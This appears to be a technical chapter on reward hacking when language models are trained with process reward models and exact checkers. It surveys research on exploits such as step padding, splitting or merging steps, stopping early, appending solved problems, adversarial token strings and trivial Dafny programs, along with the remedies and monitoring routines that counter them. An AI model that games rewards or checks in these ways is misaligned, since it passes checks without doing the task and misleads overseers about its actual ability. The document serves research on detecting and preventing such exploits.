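The four probes make six pairs. The original checker ranks the padded solution above the sound one, which counts as one error, and ties the lucky answer with the sound solution, which counts as half. Its selection error is 1.5/6 = 0.25 and its optimism is +0.16. Both come from the padded and lucky traces, so testing only the other two would have revealed no ranking errors. The developer then changes the checker to give no credit for repeated statements and to penalize false steps. On these probes, selection error and optimism both fall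 to zero.

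## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the reward used in training rises but the quality it should measure does not. A developer audits a checker on existing traces, but training then produces new ones, and some of these score well only because of a flaw in the checker or in the formula that combines its verdicts. Step rewards leave more room for reward hacking than a single reward for the final answer, because the model decides how many steps to write, where to divide them and when to stop.

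### How models exploit step rewards

The simplest exploit is padding, where a model raises the sum of its step scores by writing more steps (described in the section on training credit).

Averaging the scores removes the reward for length alone, which is why *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate a computer, uses an average. But an average still rises when the model adds easy steps to a trace that contains a mistake. If four of five steps are correct, the average is 0.8. If the model divides the four correct steps into 19 smaller ones, the average becomes 19/20 = 0.95, even though the mistake is still there. In *ScalePRM*, when the share of correct steps made up 40% of the reward, the model broke simple operations into many small steps. That reward formula led to the lowest accuracy of the four compared.

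Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The model responded by putting its whole solution into one step, because a single approved step earned the full reward. The researchers also saw models append an unrelated, already solved problem. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. A format check that allows only one answer and no text after it blocks this exploit.

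A reward that depends on the worst step can favour responses that don't attempt the problem. When Cheng and colleagues trained on such a reward without known answers, the policy eventually replied to mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response. Their PRM scores each step using only the text up to that step, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even though no solution followed.

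Exact checks don't prevent padding either. A rule that gives a fixed reward for every true statement also rewards trivial ones, much as the simple rule for household tasks rewarded the agent for looking around.

| Exploit | Reward that invites it | Sign in the training logs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating easy steps | Sum of positive step scores | Step count and total score rise, but accuracy does not |
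| Splitting one step into many | Share of steps that pass | Steps get shorter and more numerous, and a larger share pass |
| Merging all steps into one | Step rewards divided by the number of steps, or a baseline per step | Step count falls to one and tokens per step jump |
| Copying a style the judge overrates | Score from a learned judge | Stock phrases spread, and scores drop when another model rephrases the text |
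| Stopping before a risky step | Lowest step score, or penalties only | Traces shrink and lack answers, but score close to the maximum |
| Stating checkable trivia | Fixed reward for each true claim | More claims pass, but the chance of success stays the same |
| Appending a solved problem | One judge's verdict on the whole text | Traces contain two answers, or text after the first |

### An early demonstration and two remedies

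*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) documented the first exploit in the table. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and each step also earned its PRM score of at most 1.

When asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve". These contain no mathematics, but the PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Because even these scores were positive, each step added to the total reward, which reached 146, far more than the 5 given for a correct answer.

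The researchers proposed two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each PRM score $q_k$ and replaces any positive result with 0:

$$r_k = \min(q_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

An acceptable step then earns nothing, and a poor one receives a penalty. *Delta* subtracts the next step's score from the current one, $r_k = q_k - q_{k+1}$. The last step earns 0, and the one before it keeps its full score. The middle terms cancel, as they do for the value differences in the section on training credit, so the PRM contributes only the first step's score to the whole trace, however many steps follow.

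The next table shows each step's credit when training sums the rewards from that step onward. It uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.9.

| Step | PRM score | Credit with Clip | Credit with Delta | Credit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | −0.50 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | −0.50 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.50 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 (last) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clip alone penalizes the sound steps before a poor one. Delta alone gives more credit for adding another easy step than for finishing the solution, so some incentive to delay remains. Applying Clip and then Delta penalizes only the poor step.

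The combination also gave the best accuracy on MATH when the model always chose its most likely next token:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and raw PRM scores | 11.2% |
| Right answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Gao and colleagues measured the 11.2% after one pass through the training data because accuracy fell further after that. The remedies clearly prevented the collapse. It is less certain that this model learned anything from the repaired PRM scores, since adding them gained only 0.9 points over training on right answers alone. But the combination improved nearly every measure across six models, which makes a small benefit more plausible.

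A length penalty was not a reliable substitute. Even with a fixed penalty for each step, false solutions that the researchers built by repeating steps of a correct one could still score higher than the original.

### Attacking PRMs on purpose

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs in three ways, each giving an attacker more freedom than the last. They used two sizes of Skywork's PRM, which estimates the chance of success, and a 7-billion-parameter PRM from Qwen, which looks for the first error. To score a whole trace, they used the last step's score for Skywork and the lowest step score for Qwen.

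Tiwari and colleagues first edited existing solutions. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier changed the average score by less than 0.05, as it should. Changing the numbers in the question without updating the solution made the solution wrong, and lowered the average score by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. Inserting a false assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 but Skywork's by only 0.15. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models (PRMs) work mainly as detectors of fluent text. That conclusion is stronger than these results support, at least for Qwen, whose scores fell sharply for two kinds of logical error and barely changed for edits to style.

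The second test searched for strings of tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution. With 100 added tokens, the smaller Skywork PRM's score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 on eight AIME 2024 solutions. The same tokens raised it from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions to 2025 problems. The larger Skywork PRM's score rose by at most 0.07, and Qwen's score fell.

Finally, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only PRM scores as the reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", and stop. Qwen's PRM had resisted the token search but failed under ordinary training, so a PRM that withstands one kind of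 attack may still be a poor reward.

To see what Skywork's PRM was rewarding, the researchers had the trained policy's solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score on AIME 2025 problems was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 once the text was rephrased. Style therefore accounts for

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = 43\%$$

of the gain. The other 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning. It survived rephrasing, but accuracy was still close to zero, so the PRM may also have overrated elaborate calculations that were wrong.

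These training runs were an extreme case because they trained a small policy on problems it could hardly ever solve, with no reward for correct answers to limit reward hacking. The runs show that a policy can exploit these PRMs without anyone intending it, but not how quickly this would happen in a run that also rewards correct answers.

### Using the PRM only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a process reward model (PRM) when all sampled answers to a problem are wrong, because outcome rewards then provide no training signal. Before training, the paper's 7-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts on 41.7% of MATH problems. After one pass of GRPO through the data, the share was still 39.3%. The model can solve many of these problems some of the time, since a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem will still fail all eight attempts 43% of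 the time (0.9⁸).

The gate, the group-level rule mentioned in the section on training credit, allows step credit from the PRM only when no answer in a group is correct. All other groups get ordinary GRPO.

When the PRM is on, each step's value is the sum of PRM scores from that step to the end of the trace. Training subtracts the mean of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

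The comparison includes a model that learned only from PRM scores, multiplied together to give one reward per trace. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | GRPO, 1.5B | Multiplied PRM, 1.5B | VeriGate, 1.5B | GRPO, 7B | Multiplied PRM, 7B | VeriGate, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| AMC | 15.1 | 3.6 | 27.7 | 42.2 | 41.0 | 45.8 |
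| GSM8K | 71.1 | 31.2 | 72.1 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| MATH-500 | 39.8 | 14.2 | 41.6 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| Minerva | 7.4 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 18.4 | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.3 | 5.0 | 15.5 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 31.0 |
| Average | 24.8 | 10.0 | 27.8 | 42.0 | 40.9 | 43.6 |

Training on multiplied scores severely harmed the smaller model but barely harmed the larger one. Size may not be the reason, because only the larger model was trained with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. That restriction may have kept the larger model from drifting as far towards text the PRM overrates.

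The gate prevented most of the damage. Adding it to the multiplied scores raised the smaller model's GSM8K accuracy from 31.2% to 71.0% and brought its average over the six tests to 26.7%. The full method's step-level credit adds about one point to that average.

Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. A small change on a test with a low score can raise these averages a lot. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. The larger model's biggest relative gain is 50% on AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, or one more problem out of 30. Without AIME, its average relative gain is 4%. Most of the smaller model's improvement comes from AMC. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses no PRM, averaged 26.6% with the smaller model, so step scores may improve on a well-tuned outcome reward by closer to one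 point than three.

Scores from a second PRM showed the hacking more clearly than accuracy did. The model trained on multiplied scores averaged 0.51 on the PRM used in training but 0.03 on the Math-Shepherd PRM. The VeriGate model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The two PRMs may use different scales, so a low score from one proves little without a comparison between models. Both models got fewer than 2% of the answers right in this test, so VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score is weak evidence that it improved the reasoning.

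### What the invariance result covers

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that VeriGate ignores certain distortions of the PRM's output. Let $c_{i,j}$ be the summed score from step $j$ of trace $i$ to the end. If training changes every such sum for a problem in the same way,

$$c'_{i,j} = a\,c_{i,j} + b \quad \text{with } a > 0,$$

then the mean changes to $a\bar{c} + b$ and the standard deviation is multiplied by $a$. Both constants cancel, and every advantage stays the same. A phrase that raised all the sums in a group by 0.2 would therefore earn the model nothing.

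The result doesn't apply to a phrase that appears in only some of the traces. Those traces would score above the group average, and training would make the phrase more likely. New behaviors usually start this way, appearing in only some traces at first.

The proof also applies to the sums, not to the PRM's scores for single steps. If the PRM adds 0.1 to every step's score, the sum rises by 0.3 for a step with two steps after it and by 0.1 for the last step. The value of $b$ is then not the same for every step, so the condition fails.

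Padding remains possible for a similar reason. Suppose two failed traces have two and four steps, and the PRM gives every step 0.5. Summing the rewards from each step to the end gives 1 and 0.5 for the short trace and 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for the long one. After normalization, the first step of the long trace gets +1.7 and the first step of the short trace gets −0.2, although both steps had the same PRM score. The gate limits how often this happens, but on hard problems the credit still favours early steps in longer traces.

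### Exact checkers can be exploited too

Replacing the PRM with an exact checker removes mistaken verdicts, but the checker may still check the wrong property. This can happen in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. As *SpecRL* (2026) explains, a Dafny specification has `requires` clauses, which state what must be true of the inputs, and `ensures` clauses, which state what must be true of the result. One example in the paper is a program that finds the largest number in a list of natural numbers, with an `ensures` clause stating that the result is at least as large as every element. With that clause alone, the verifier would also accept a program that returns the sum of the list.

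Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for given specifications. The reward came in stages:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the program builds and Dafny verifies it} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it builds but Dafny cannot verify it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

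A program that changed the specification or switched off verification also got 0. The stages give partial credit for the finished program, not for individual reasoning steps, but the same question about exact checking applies to them.

The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Because the reward includes partial credit, Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of the programs. Tan then read the outputs that the software had logged for five held-out tasks. In one, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. Dafny correctly verified this program, but it is useless. In another, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. That program is correct, so the flaw is in the task.

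The logs contained other signs of exploitation: the programs shrank to a few lines and hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the gain came from exploitation.

Tan next had a language model rate the specifications in a larger collection and kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. With a model of the same size, held-out reward on these tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Some of the difference from the first run must come from harder tasks, so the difference doesn't measure exploitation either. A later run used a 30-billion-parameter model that could read Dafny's error messages and try up to four times. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. This rise is the fairest measure of progress in the thesis. Tan compares the 31.1% with the earlier run's 9.7%, but the 9.7% is an average reward (0.097) from a smaller model with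 one attempt.

Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case in logic. Models had to find a general rule, but the program checked only the labels the rule assigned to the examples. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

With an exact checker, reward hacking exploits flaws in the specification or the reward formula rather than wrong verdicts on individual steps. Developers still benefit, because they can read and correct a specification much more easily than a process reward model's parameters.

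### Correct steps and the source of the answer

Step checks can catch a right answer that follows from false steps, but even a perfect check of every written step doesn't show that those steps produced the answer. In the algebra problem used earlier, a model might recall from its training data that x = 14 and then write a correct derivation to go with it. A program would approve every line, even though the answer didn't depend on any of them.

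A developer can test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by changing a step and letting the model continue. If the first line becomes 3x − 13 + 5 = 2x + 7, the solution changes from x = 14 to x = 15. A model that answers 15 has used the line, while one that still answers 14 may have remembered the answer or corrected the error without saying so. One trial can't distinguish these two explanations, but many trials can show how often answers follow the written steps.

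Rewarding a model's visible reasoning can make it less informative to overseers, because the model learns to write what earns approval, whether or not that reflects how it reached its answer. This matters little to a student who only needs a valid derivation, but much more to someone who reads the reasoning to find out why the model acted as it did.

### A monitoring routine

Developers can catch many of these exploits by repeating a few measurements on a fixed set of problems during training, for example every 20 updates.

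A second checker that plays no part in the reward can help detect reward hacking. If the two checkers' scores rise together at first and then diverge, the policy has probably found something that only the first checker overrates. The second checker should be trained on different data and labels, since similar judges make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges provided about as much independent evidence as two.

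Exact checks on held-out problems show whether the model is still learning the task, provided the sample is large enough to reveal a decline. With 200 problems and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two independent measurements is about 5 percentage points, so it is reasonable to stop and investigate after a drop of 10 points.

Recording step counts and lengths adds almost no overhead, but developers should record them separately for right and wrong answers. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, wrong answers were long and repetitive for hundreds of updates without doing visible harm. At update 361, answers that the checker accepted also started to become long and repetitive, and training collapsed by update 365. Developers should also find out why step counts changed before calling the change hacking. In *ExpRL* (2026), many traces ended up with one marked step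 or none after training on process rewards. The researchers traced this mainly to a length penalty, because a related model trained without the penalty kept a wide range of step counts.

Finally, someone should read the wrong answers with the highest step scores, since these are the most likely to be exploits, including ones that no existing measurement covers. If a tenth of these traces use the same trick, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one example. Someone should also read traces that passed an exact checker, because Tan's weak specifications would never have appeared among the failures.

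The checker also needs new audits as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

When a measurement reveals a problem, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint and repair the reward. Adding the measurement to the reward would give the policy a new target to exploit. Cheng and colleagues gave no reward to answers that their repetition score flagged, and the model learned to repeat itself in ways the score didn't detect.
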